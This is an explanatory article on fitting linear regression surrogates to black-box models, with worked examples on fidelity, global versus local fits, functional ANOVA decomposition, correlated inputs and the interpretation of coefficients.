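# Linear regression as a simplified stand-in for a complex model

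## What is a linear surrogate, and why fit one?

A linear surrogate is a weighted sum that approximates a more complicated model. An analyst runs the complicated model on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and uses linear regression to fit the weighted sum to them. The sum has one weight per input, so a person can read it, unlike the millions of parameters in a neural network. It almost never matches the model exactly, because it can't represent a curved response to an input or an effect of one input that depends on the value of another.

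The complicated model is usually called the *black-box model*. It can be any function f that takes an input x (a loan application, a patient's record, an essay) and returns an output f(x), as long as someone can supply inputs and see the outputs. The formula may be private, as with a commercial credit score, but it doesn't have to be. A neural network with published weights also counts, because people can learn very little from reading the weights.

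A *surrogate* is a simpler model g that an analyst fits to the outputs of f. It is a linear surrogate when it has the form

g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

with a constant b₀ and one weight, or coefficient, for each of the p inputs. Statisticians often use "linear" more loosely. As Barton (2022) explains in *Tutorial: Metamodeling for Simulation*, the word in "linear regression" refers to the way the unknown coefficients enter the formula, so a linear regression may contain x₁² or x₁x₅ as a term and trace a curve. A linear surrogate in the strict sense has no such terms.

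### Fitting the weights

The analyst first chooses inputs, usually real cases from a data set or altered copies of them, and runs the black-box model on each. Least squares then picks the constant and the weights that make the sum of squared gaps, Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))², as small as possible. The method is old: Legendre published it first and Gauss later justified it, as Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. It needs no trial and error, because one matrix formula gives the answer:

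b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

Here X holds the inputs, one row per case with a leading 1 for the constant, y is the column of model outputs, and the prime swaps rows and columns. A common variant, ridge regression, adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The Alan Turing Institute's *Ridge Regression Surrogates* notes that the penalty can hide inputs that matter but do not dominate. When f returns a probability p, analysts often fit the surrogate to the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), because the logit, like a weighted sum, can take any value, while p must lie between 0 and 1.

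The gaps that remain mean something different here from what they mean in ordinary statistics. A regression on real-world data misses partly because the world is noisy. Most trained models return the same output every time they receive the same input, so if the surrogate has all of the model's inputs, there is no noise to blame, and the gaps come from behaviour that a weighted sum cannot express. (Functional decomposition, which splits f into the separate and joint effects of its inputs, is the formal way to sort them.)

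### Fidelity, worked by hand

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The usual measure is R², which is one minus the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's outputs. In a fictional example, a lender's model estimates an applicant's chance of default, in percent, from the number of payments they have missed. The last column gives the default rate the lender later observed, which is not used in the fit.

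| Missed payments x | Model output f | Surrogate g | Gap f − g | Gap squared | (f − 8)² | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 13 |

The mean of x is 2 and the mean of f is 8. With one input, the least-squares weight is the sum of (x − 2)(f − 8) divided by the sum of (x − 2)². That is (12 + 5 + 0 + 3 + 20)/10 = 4. The constant is 8 − 4 × 2 = 0, so the surrogate is g = 4x. The squared gaps add up to 14 and the squared distances from the mean to 174, which gives

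R² = 1 − 14/174 ≈ 0.92.

An R² of 1 is a perfect match. A surrogate that returned 8 for every applicant would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. Least squares with a constant cannot score below 0 on the rows used to fit it, but it can on new ones, so a careful analyst measures fidelity on inputs not used in the fit. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, fitted their surrogates' weights on one group of stroke patients, then computed R² on the inputs of 7,686 patients who joined the trial later, without using any patient's actual outcome.

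With an R² of 0.92, the surrogate predicts the lender's model's output closely, but it describes how the model works less well. The surrogate adds 4 points for each missed payment, while the model adds 1, 3, 5 and 7 points for successive missed payments, an average of 4.

There is no accepted threshold for how high a surrogate's R² must be before people should interpret its weights. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), which examines surrogates of a neural network that grades essays, treats adequate fidelity as a precondition for interpreting a surrogate. In that study, small linear combinations of essay features reached only moderate R². A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves and interactions, reached between 0.81 and 0.95, which still left 5% to 19% of the variance in the grader's outputs unexplained.

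### Outcomes, outputs and replacement

The same software and the same formula can serve quite different purposes, and people often mistake one for another.

A regression fit to a model's outputs describes the model, while one fit to real outcomes describes the world. In the lender's table, regressing the model's outputs on missed payments gives 4x. Regressing the observed default rate on missed payments gives 4 + 2x, so each missed payment goes with 2 more points of actual default. An analyst who mistook the model's slope for the real one would report that missed payments are twice as dangerous as they are.

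High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. The surrogate's squared errors against the observed rates add up to 44, the same as the squared distances of those rates from their mean, so its R² is exactly 0. The black-box model does slightly worse, with an R² of −0.05. The surrogate closely matches a bad model, as it should for someone investigating that model.

The remaining use of a linear surrogate is to replace the complex model. Insurers have reason to want this because their pricing software is designed for simple formulas and their regulators are used to them. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* compares three models on French motor insurance data: a generalised linear model (GLM, a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve) trained on the claims themselves, a large ensemble of decision trees built with XGBoost, and a second GLM trained on the ensemble's predictions.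 The second GLM predicted about as well as the ensemble, and the article concludes that a GLM can replicate such a model. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because two models can have equal average errors and still disagree about most policyholders. The first GLM also matched the ensemble on one of the two error measures, so the second had little extra accuracy to gain from imitating the ensemble.

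### Global and local surrogates

The inputs used to fit a surrogate determine what it describes. A *global* surrogate covers the whole distribution of inputs that the model receives in use. A *local* surrogate covers only inputs similar to one case, and can be used to estimate, for example, what would have changed the output for a particular applicant.

Global and local fits can differ a great deal without either being a mistake. In the lender's table, a fit to applicants with 0 to 2 missed payments gives a weight of 2, and a fit to those with 2 to 4 gives 6. The global weight of 4 is right for neither group. For an applicant with four missed payments who wants to know how much one fewer would have helped, the relevant figure is the local weight of 6.

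To fit a local surrogate, an analyst usually generates altered copies of the case and gives the closest ones the most weight, as the popular method LIME does. Fidelity then becomes a weighted R²:

R²(local) = 1 − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

where wᵢ shrinks with distance from the case and f̄ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) takes the plain R² on freshly perturbed samples around the case instead. Since the neighbourhood is the analyst's choice, Yao and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a local fit also report how they defined the neighbourhood, and what fraction of test cases had an acceptable fit.

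Local and global R² values are not directly comparable, because each measures error relative to how much the model's outputs vary on its own set of inputs. The local fit, which covers 0 to 2 missed payments, has the same R² as the global fit, 0.92. But its largest gap from the model's output is 0.67 points, while the global fit's is 2 points.

### From slow simulations to neural networks

The practice began with computer simulations that were too slow to run as often as their users wanted. An engineer might need results for thousands of settings of a program that simulates a queue or a warehouse. A *metamodel* is a fast formula that approximates such a simulation. Barton credits Robert Blanning with proposing the idea in 1974 and Jack Kleijnen with developing it. Kleijnen's short 1975 note, *A Comment on Blanning's "Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis"*, proposed using linear regression as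 the metamodel. The regression weights would measure how sensitive an output such as mean waiting time is to factors a manager controls, like the number of service stations, and to ones nobody controls, like the arrival rate. If the best plan depended heavily on the arrival rate, the manager would need a better estimate of it or a plan less sensitive to it.

Barton's teaching example shows how a linear fit goes wrong. He simulated a single queue with one arrival per unit of time, ran it three times at each of six mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95, and averaged the waits of 5,000 customers in each run. Waits in a queue rise slowly at first and then steeply as the server nears full capacity. The fitted line was −44.19 + 61.42x, where x is the mean service time, and it predicts a wait of about −1.2 at a service time of 0.7. Adding a squared term helped, and adding a cubed term brought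 the curve closer to the data but made it dip, so that over part of the range slower service appeared to shorten the wait. Fitting a quadratic to the logarithm of the waiting time worked better.

In the 1990s researchers turned the same idea on neural networks. Earlier methods had extracted rules from a trained network by searching for them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), treated extraction as a learning problem instead, with the network as an oracle that labels any example the learner cares to construct. Their later algorithm TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree this way. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class, and reported it separately from accuracy.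 On a heart-disease data set the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time and classified 81.8% of patients correctly, against 84.5% for the network. A standard tree-learning program trained directly on the patient records managed 71.0%. So a simple model may do better by copying a good complex one than by learning from the data, which is the best argument for using surrogates as replacements. (Psychologists have fitted regressions in much the same way to the judgements of human experts.)

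### What people use surrogates for

Surrogates can help debug a model, and the places where a surrogate fails to match the model can be as informative as its weights. Liu and Yang trained 8 clinical models on data from the International Stroke Trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some of the flaws lowered the model's logit by 1.0 for a particular subgroup, such as patients who met two or three set conditions. To measure such an effect, they used least squares to fit the model's logits on main effects alone (the separate effects of each input), then added a term that equals 1 for the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient of that term is the difference between the model's logits for the subgroup and what the separate effects would imply.

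A script found all 24 planted flaws, using this measure to search for subgroups and other measures to search for reversed risk factors and sudden steps, but its writers knew which kinds of flaw to look for. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which was not told what kinds to look for, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports were false or trivial by the check that the study had fixed in advance.

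Auditors often have a harder problem, because the owner of a risk score will not let them query it. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) work from a data set that already contains the scores. They fit one transparent model to the scores and another of the same form to what later happened to the people scored, then compare the two. Their models are sums of curves plus some pairwise interactions, so they are richer than a linear surrogate, but the same reasoning applies to both. They checked the method on a published score for weapon possession in police stops, which was an easy test because the score is itself a weighted sum. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The model fitted to the score recovered those points and gave zero to everything else.

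The Chicago Police Department released 16 features and stated that its risk score used 8 of them. The model fitted to the scores gave no importance to the other 8, which include race and sex, but the model fitted to the outcomes did. An auditor who had regressed only the outcomes could therefore have wrongly concluded that the score relied on race. Tan and colleagues also found that COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, rated African Americans as higher risk than the recorded outcomes warranted. This result is less certain because their statistical test indicated that the data probably lacked at least one feature that COMPAS uses, and the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased.

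People also use surrogates to predict how an intervention, meaning a change to an input, would affect the model's output. Metamodels were originally built for this, and researchers now also predict the effects of ablation, which means removing or masking part of an input, a training set or a network. These predictions apply only to the model's output. Suppose a clerk changes an application from three missed payments to two. The surrogate predicts that the lender's model will lower its estimate of default risk by 4 points, and the model lowers it by 5. The clerk's edit doesn't change the applicant's actual chance of defaulting.

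## What does linear regression remove from a model?

Linear regression removes joint effects and curvature from a model. The lender's model has one input, so the 8% of variance that its surrogate missed was all curvature. A model with two or more inputs can lose both at once. To tell the two losses apart, an analyst needs a way to split any function into parts that depend on single inputs and parts that depend on groups of inputs.

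### Splitting a function into components

A *functional decomposition* writes f as a constant, plus one function for each input, plus one function for each group of inputs. With three inputs it is

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

The functions of one input are the *main effects*, and the functions of two or more are the *interactions*. Together with the constant, they add up to f exactly.

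The decomposition has one component for every subset of the inputs, including the empty subset, so p inputs give 2ᵖ components. Ten inputs give 1,024: a constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 848 interactions among four or more inputs. (*Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives 90 pairs and 720 triples, which counts each pair twice and each triple six times.) A linear surrogate of a ten-input model keeps 11 of the 1,024 components, the constant and the 10 main effects, and makes each main effect a straight line.

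### Why the components need rules

Many different sets of components add up to the same f. Molnar's chapter gives a deliberately silly example for a function of three inputs. It sets the constant to 0.12, the main effect of x₁ to 2x₁ plus the number of shoes you own, and the other main effects and all two-way interactions to zero. The three-way interaction is then defined as whatever is left over. These components add up to f for any function f, but they are useless for explaining it.

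The same freedom causes trouble in ordinary work. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, demonstrate it with two yes/no inputs. Suppose a bank's rule flags a payment (output 1) if at least one of two warning signs is present. All of these formulas describe the rule:

- f = OR(x₁, x₂)
- f = x₁ + x₂ − AND(x₁, x₂)
- f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½XOR(x₁, x₂)

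AND equals 1 when both signs are present, and XOR equals 1 when exactly one is. Someone reading the OR formula would conclude that neither sign has an effect of its own. In the AND formula, each sign adds 1 and having both subtracts 1. In the XOR formula, each sign adds a half. All three formulas give the same output for every payment, so no amount of data on the rule's behaviour would help us choose between the readings.

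The terms in a formula with continuous inputs also depend on how the formula is written. The expression x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two main-effect terms and an interaction term, but it can be rewritten as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no separate term for either input. An input can also have an effect without having its own term. In the formula x₁x₂, for example, raising x₁ always raises the result if both inputs are always positive.

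### Functional ANOVA

The standard rule gives an interaction only what its smaller groups of inputs cannot account for. The result is *functional ANOVA*, short for functional analysis of variance. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, recount, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, meaning inputs whose values carry no information about one another. It uses averages over a stated distribution of inputs and works upwards from the constant:

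1. The constant is the mean output, f₀ = E[f(X)].
2. For a main effect, hold one input at a value, average the output over all the others, and subtract the constant: fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(X) | xⱼ] − f₀.
3. For a pair, hold two inputs fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and both main effects: fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[f(X) | xⱼ, xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀.
4. For a larger group, do the same and subtract every component that belongs to a smaller subset of the group.

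With independent inputs, the components have three useful properties. Every component except the constant has a mean of zero. An interaction even averages to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed, so no main effect can remain inside it. Any two components are also orthogonal, which means that their product averages to zero and they are therefore uncorrelated. (They need not be independent, as the lecture slides *Additive Decomposition* wrongly describe them: the main effect of x₁ and the interaction of x₁ with x₂ both vary with x₁.) And since there are no covariances to worry about, the variances add up:

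Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + … + Var(f₁₂) + … + Var(f₁₂…ₚ)

A component's share of the total variance is its *Sobol index*.

For the payment rule, if all four combinations of warning signs are equally common, the mean output is 0.75. Each main effect is +0.25 when the warning sign is present and −0.25 when it is absent. The interaction is +0.25 when exactly one warning sign is present and −0.25 otherwise, so each of the three components accounts for a third of the variance. This decomposition is the XOR version with its parts centred on zero. An AND rule, which requires both warning signs, would have the same interaction with plus and minus swapped, so on this definition AND and OR differ only in their means and in the sign of the interaction.

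The slides give a nonlinear example, f = 2 + x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂, where each input takes the whole numbers from −10 to 10. x₁² and x₂² each average 36.67, and x₁x₂ averages 0. The constant is therefore f₀ = 2, the main effects are f₁ = x₁² − 36.67 and f₂ = 36.67 − x₂², and the interaction is f₁₂ = x₁x₂. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 10, these four terms are 2, −11.67, −63.33 and 50, which add up to −23, the value of f. Over the whole grid, the main effects account for 61% of the variance and the interaction for 39%.

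Software often produces a model whose interactions still contain main effects. Lengerich and colleagues wrote an algorithm that corrects this for models built from decision trees, which can be laid out as tables of numbers. It subtracts the average of each row of an interaction table and adds it to the matching main effect, does the same with the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. This doesn't change the model's outputs. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until the algorithm corrected it.

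### Two restrictions

Seen as a functional decomposition, a linear surrogate is a constant plus main effects under two restrictions:

- every interaction is zero
- every main effect is a straight line.

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) drops the straight-line restriction but still excludes interactions. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each term bⱼxⱼ with a smooth function sⱼ(xⱼ) that averages zero and whose shape is estimated from the data. To estimate the function at a given input value, their basic method fits a least-squares line to the cases nearest that value and takes the line's height there. The analyst decides how many neighbours to include. If every fit includes all the cases, the curve becomes the ordinary regression line, so linear regression is the least flexible GAM. With several inputs, the procedure smooths one at a time and cycles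 through them repeatedly. "Generalised" means that the output may be a transformed quantity such as the logit.

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their models to real outcomes, such as whether patients survived. Tan and colleagues used GAMs as surrogates by fitting sums of curves, plus terms for some pairs of variables, to risk scores.

Functional ANOVA breaks a finished model into components and keeps all of them, including those that nobody can plot. Regression builds a model using only the components that the analyst permits, and it never estimates the others. When the regression is a surrogate for another model, the differences between the two models' predictions usually contain no noise, so they measure what the permitted components fail to reproduce.

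The two approaches agree when the inputs are independent, because interactions are then uncorrelated with any function of a single input, so leaving them out doesn't change the main effects. The GAM that best fits f is exactly f₀ + f₁ + … + fₚ, and the best linear surrogate replaces each of those curves with its least-squares line. The variance of f therefore divides into three shares. The linear surrogate's R² is the share due to straight-line effects, the GAM's increase in R² over the linear surrogate is the share due to curvature, and the variance the GAM leaves unexplained is the share due to interactions.

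For the function from the slides, a linear surrogate has an R² of 0, while a GAM reaches 0.61. The function's main effects are parabolas centred on the middle of the grid, and the best straight line through such a parabola is flat, so the linear surrogate is the constant 2.

### The same product on two ranges

The function f = x₁x₂ is simple enough to decompose completely by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform on [0, 1], so each has mean ½ and variance 1/12.

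The constant is ½ × ½ = ¼. With x₁ held fixed, the average of x₁x₂ is x₁/2, so the main effect is f₁ = x₁/2 − ¼ = ½(x₁ − ½), and f₂ has the same form. Subtracting all of this from the product leaves

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − ½(x₁ − ½) − ½(x₂ − ½) − ¼ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ = ½(x₁ − ½) | ¼ × 1/12 = 3/144 | 3/7 |
| f₂ = ½(x₂ − ½) | ¼ × 1/12 = 3/144 | 3/7 |
| f₁₂ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 | 1/7 |
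| Total | 7/144 | 1 |

Computing the variance of the product directly gives the same total, 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144.

Both main effects are straight lines, so the linear surrogate loses only the interaction. The surrogate is g = −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, and its R² is 6/7, or about 0.86, which a GAM cannot improve on. The gap between f and g is the interaction f₁₂, which is largest at the corners of the square. When both inputs are 0, the surrogate gives −¼, although the product is never negative on this range.

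If the inputs are instead uniform on [−1, 1] and the formula stays the same, each input has a mean of 0, so the constant is 0. For any fixed x₁, the average of x₁x₂ over x₂ is also 0, and the same is true with the inputs swapped, so both main effects are 0. The interaction is then the whole function, x₁x₂, and accounts for all of the variance, 1/9. The best linear surrogate and the best GAM both return 0 for every input and have an R² of 0.

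The input x₁ still affects the output on this range. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers the output when x₂ is negative, and these changes cancel over the whole range. A main effect of zero means that an input makes no difference on average, but the input can still make a large difference in every case. On [0, 1], x₂ is never negative, so nothing cancels.

For independent inputs that share a mean m and a variance v, each main effect of x₁x₂ has variance m²v and the interaction has variance v². The linear surrogate therefore has

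R² = 2m² / (2m² + v).

On [10, 11] this is 0.9996. An analyst working on [10, 11] could truthfully report that the function is almost perfectly additive, and another working on [−1, 1] that it is nothing but interaction, because interaction depends on both the formula and the distribution of inputs. The surrogate's weights change too, from ½ on [0, 1] to 0 on [−1, 1]. A surrogate fitted on [0, 1] and used on [−1, 1] would have a mean squared error of 49/144 against a variance of 16/144, giving an R² of about −2.1.

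This has misled researchers. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a simulation study of whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. One of its artificial data sets, labelled "interaction only", came from multiplying two variants together. Under functional ANOVA, each variant has a main effect of 0.5 in that data set and 1.5 in the one labelled "synergistic", while the interaction is equally strong in both. The main effects therefore differed unintentionally between the data sets, which partly explains the study's pessimistic results for random forests.

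The scale of the output also affects what linear regression removes. Lengerich and colleagues point out that log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so taking logarithms removes the interaction and lets a GAM fit perfectly. But a linear surrogate's R² on (0, 1] falls from 0.86 to 0.75, because each logarithm is curved. Fitting a surrogate to logits instead of probabilities involves the same kind of choice, since effects that add up on the logit scale generally don't add up on the probability scale.

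The shares for all these cases, with independent inputs, are:

| Function | Inputs | Straight lines | Curvature | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 0 to 4 missed payments | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | uniform on [0, 1] | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| x₁x₂ | uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| log(x₁x₂) | uniform on (0, 1] | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 + x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ | whole numbers, −10 to 10 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

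### When inputs are correlated

Real inputs are rarely independent. For example, income is correlated with age, and missed payments with debt. When inputs are dependent, the step-by-step procedure for functional ANOVA gives wrong answers even for a perfectly linear model.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or +1 equally often and agree in 80% of cases, and let f = x₁ + x₂. When x₁ is 1, x₂ averages 0.6, so the recipe gives a main effect of 1.6x₁, and likewise 1.6x₂. These effects are too large, so the recipe adds an interaction term of −0.6(x₁ + x₂) to bring the total back to f, even though f contains no interaction.

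One solution is to average over x₂ as if it were independent of x₁, which correctly returns x₁ and x₂. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) propose a decomposition in which each main effect plus the constant equals the input's *partial dependence plot*. To draw the plot, an analyst sets the input to one value in every row of the data, leaves the other columns as they are, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. However, some of the altered rows may describe impossible cases, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment, for which the model's output may be arbitrary.

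*Generalised functional ANOVA* keeps the real joint distribution and requires fewer components to be uncorrelated. Charles Stone developed it in 1994, and Giles Hooker reformulated it in 2007 as a constrained least-squares problem. A component must still be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. So f₁₂ must be uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, but f₁ may correlate with f₂, and f₁₂ with f₃. For the example above, this gives the components x₁ and x₂, with no interaction.

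The variances of the components, however, no longer sum to the variance of f. In the example, f has a variance of 3.2 and each main effect has a variance of 1. The remaining 1.2 comes from the correlation between the main effects, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. The components are also harder to find because, as *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) explains, an analyst has to solve for them together rather than one after another from the constant upwards.

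The decomposition is also not always unique. If a data set records height in both centimetres and inches, any effect of height could be attributed to either column. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two assumptions that are weaker than independence, one of which rules out such exact duplication. An earlier proof, in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), required the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of what it would be if separate groups of inputs were independent. That excludes many ordinary data sets, because some combinations of input values never occur in them.

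*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes computing the components as a difficult and open problem when inputs are dependent. Ferrere and colleagues made progress in the same year by finding an explicit set of building-block functions for each component, which lets an analyst estimate the components with least squares. Their proof assumes that every combination of inputs within a box has some minimum density, and they left the accuracy of the estimates to later work.

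Worse, when three or more inputs are statistically dependent, an interaction that a linear surrogate leaves out can reappear as a weight on an input that has no part in it. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let f = x₁x₂. A third input x₃ has no role in f but equals x₁x₂ in 90% of cases. Least squares then gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0 and x₃ a weight of 0.8, with an R² of 0.64. The surrogate fits moderately well, yet it puts all its weight on the only input that the model doesn't use. This can't happen when the inputs are independent.

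### How much trained models lose

There is some evidence that most of the 2ᵖ components are negligible in practice. Ferrere and colleagues trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on each of six data sets with between 8 and 81 inputs, on subjects such as bicycle hire, house prices and superconductors. They then rebuilt each model's outputs from either main effects alone or main effects and pairwise interactions. The R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the twelve models, and from 0.86 to 0.94 for the five rebuilt from main effects alone.

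Part of the shortfall probably comes from estimation rather than missing interactions. Ferrere and colleagues also tested neural additive models, which are networks built without interactions, so main effects should reproduce them perfectly. The R² was 1.00 on two data sets but only 0.94 on the Californian house prices.

These figures are encouraging for GAMs fitted to models of ordinary tabular data. They don't measure how well a linear surrogate would do, because the main effects in the experiment could curve. To find out how much worse straight lines fit a particular model than curves do, an analyst can fit a linear surrogate and a GAM to the model's outputs and compare their R² on new inputs.

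## What do the coefficients mean when the model is not linear?

If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, each coefficient of its surrogate is the change in the output for one more unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the model is not linear, least squares still produces a coefficient for every input, but the coefficient has a different meaning, which can't be seen from the number alone. It now depends on the inputs used in the fit as well as on the model. Statisticians, economists and a philosopher of science have proposed several ways to interpret it.

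### The best linear approximation

The *best linear approximation* to f is the function g = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ that minimizes the mean squared error E[(f − g)²], where E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs, such as that of the lender's applicants. A surrogate fitted to a random sample from that distribution estimates g, and the estimate improves as the sample grows.

Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero for each coefficient in turn gives the *normal equations*:

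- E[f − g] = 0, from the constant b₀
- E[xⱼ(f − g)] = 0, from each weight bⱼ.

These p + 1 equations in p + 1 unknowns have a single solution as long as no input is an exact weighted sum of the others. With one input, the slope is b₁ = Cov(x, f)/Var(x).

The covariance of an input with the error is E[xⱼ(f − g)] − E[xⱼ]E[f − g]. Both terms are zero, so the error is uncorrelated with every input. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) emphasise in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that this is a consequence of least squares, not an assumption about the data. The correlation is zero however badly the surrogate fits, so it is useless as a check on the surrogate.

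"Uncorrelated" is also a much weaker property than "independent". In the lender's table, the gaps between model and surrogate are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. They are uncorrelated with the number of missed payments, even though that number determines the gap exactly. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients Under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, warn that any relationship with finite variances can be written as a linear equation plus an uncorrelated error, so writing a relationship this way does not show that it is linear.

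### The slope depends on the inputs

Buja and colleagues show that the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a function depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear. Some changes in the input distribution will therefore change the coefficients for a nonlinear function, even though the function itself stays the same.

A simple example is f = x² with x uniform on an interval [a, b]. If m = (a + b)/2 is the midpoint and u = x − m, then x² = m² + 2mu + u². The first term is constant, and u² is uncorrelated with u because u is symmetric around zero. Only 2mu contributes to the regression slope, which is therefore 2m = a + b.

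| Interval | Slope | Constant | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| [0, 10] | 10 | −16.67 | 0.94 |
| [10, 11] | 21 | −110.17 | 0.9998 |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | −1 | −0.17 | 0.94 |

The same function can have a positive, negative or zero fitted slope, depending on the input distribution. You can't tell from a high R² which slope is right, since the fits on [0, 1] and [0, 10] are equally good but their slopes differ tenfold. Some changes of distribution leave the slope the same. For example, the slope on [0.25, 0.75] equals the slope on [0, 1] because the two intervals have the same midpoint.

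Brannath and Scharpenberg give a formula for the regression slope when the model is a quadratic, c₀ + c₁x + c₂x². If the distribution of x is symmetric, the slope is c₁ + 2c₂E[x], which is the steepness of the curve at the mean input. For 1 + x + x², the slope is 1 when x is normal with mean 0 and −1 when the mean is −1. A skewed distribution adds another term, c₂ times the third central moment divided by the variance. For an exponential distribution, this term also equals 2c₂E[x].

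This matters most when someone compares two groups. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical study of income and education in which women and men share one curved relationship but have different levels of education. A linear regression finds different slopes for the two groups, and the analyst wrongly concludes that education affects income differently for women and men. An auditor of the lender's model could make the same mistake. If one group of applicants has 0 to 2 missed payments and another has 2 to 4, surrogates fitted separately to each group have weights of 2 and 6. The model would seem to penalize each missed payment three times as much in the second group, although it has no information about groups.

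With a single input, a plot would show the problem. Buja and colleagues point out that it is very hard to diagnose with many inputs, because two data sets can have the same average and spread for every input but differ in which values occur together.

Random sampling of the inputs also makes the slope vary, even when the model has no noise. If two analysts each draw 100 random inputs from [0, 1] and square them, they will fit slightly different lines because their points fall on different parts of the curve. The usual formula for the standard error of a slope treats the gaps between the curve and the line as random noise of constant size. In this example it gives about 0.026, while the large-sample formula that Buja and colleagues recommend, called the sandwich estimator, gives 0.032. Refitting the surrogate on resampled rows gives nearly the same answer as the sandwich estimator. For other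 functions and distributions, the usual standard error can be too large. An analyst who can easily run the model on more inputs can mostly avoid the issue by doing so, which shrinks the sampling error but does not change the curvature.

### "One more unit, all else equal"

On [0, 1], the surrogate for x² has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising x by 0.1 always raises the output by 0.1. The actual increase is 0.01 when x starts at 0 and 0.19 when x starts at 0.9, so no single slope could match both.

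The "all else equal" part fails too. If f contains an interaction, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and the surrogate doesn't specify those values. If the inputs are correlated, one input's coefficient may also include an effect that belongs to another.

The statistician David Freedman objected to using regression when the model is wrong, asking why anyone should care how precisely they had estimated "the wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues, who quote him, reply that the parameter isn't wrong but needs a different interpretation. They are right only if at least one of the available interpretations is useful.

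### An average of slopes between pairs

For two cases with inputs x and x′, the slope of the line through them is (f(x) − f(x′))/(x − x′). When there is only one input variable, the regression slope is the average of these slopes over all pairs, with each pair weighted by (x − x′)², the squared distance between its inputs.

The lender's table has ten pairs:

| Pairs | Slopes | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
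| 1 payment apart | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| 2 payments apart | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 3 payments apart | 3, 5 | 9 |
| 4 payments apart | 4 | 16 |

The weights sum to 50 and the weighted slopes to 200, so the average is 4, as before. The comparison between an applicant with no missed payments and one with four has 32% of the weight. The four comparisons between applicants who differ by a single missed payment together have only 8%, although people usually have these in mind when they read the coefficient.

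With several inputs, an analyst first *adjusts* each input by regressing it on all the others and keeping what is left over. Each input's coefficient is then the weighted average of pairwise slopes of the output against that adjusted input. Berk and colleagues therefore propose describing a coefficient as the average ratio of differences in output to differences in the input, "linearly adjusted" for the other inputs.

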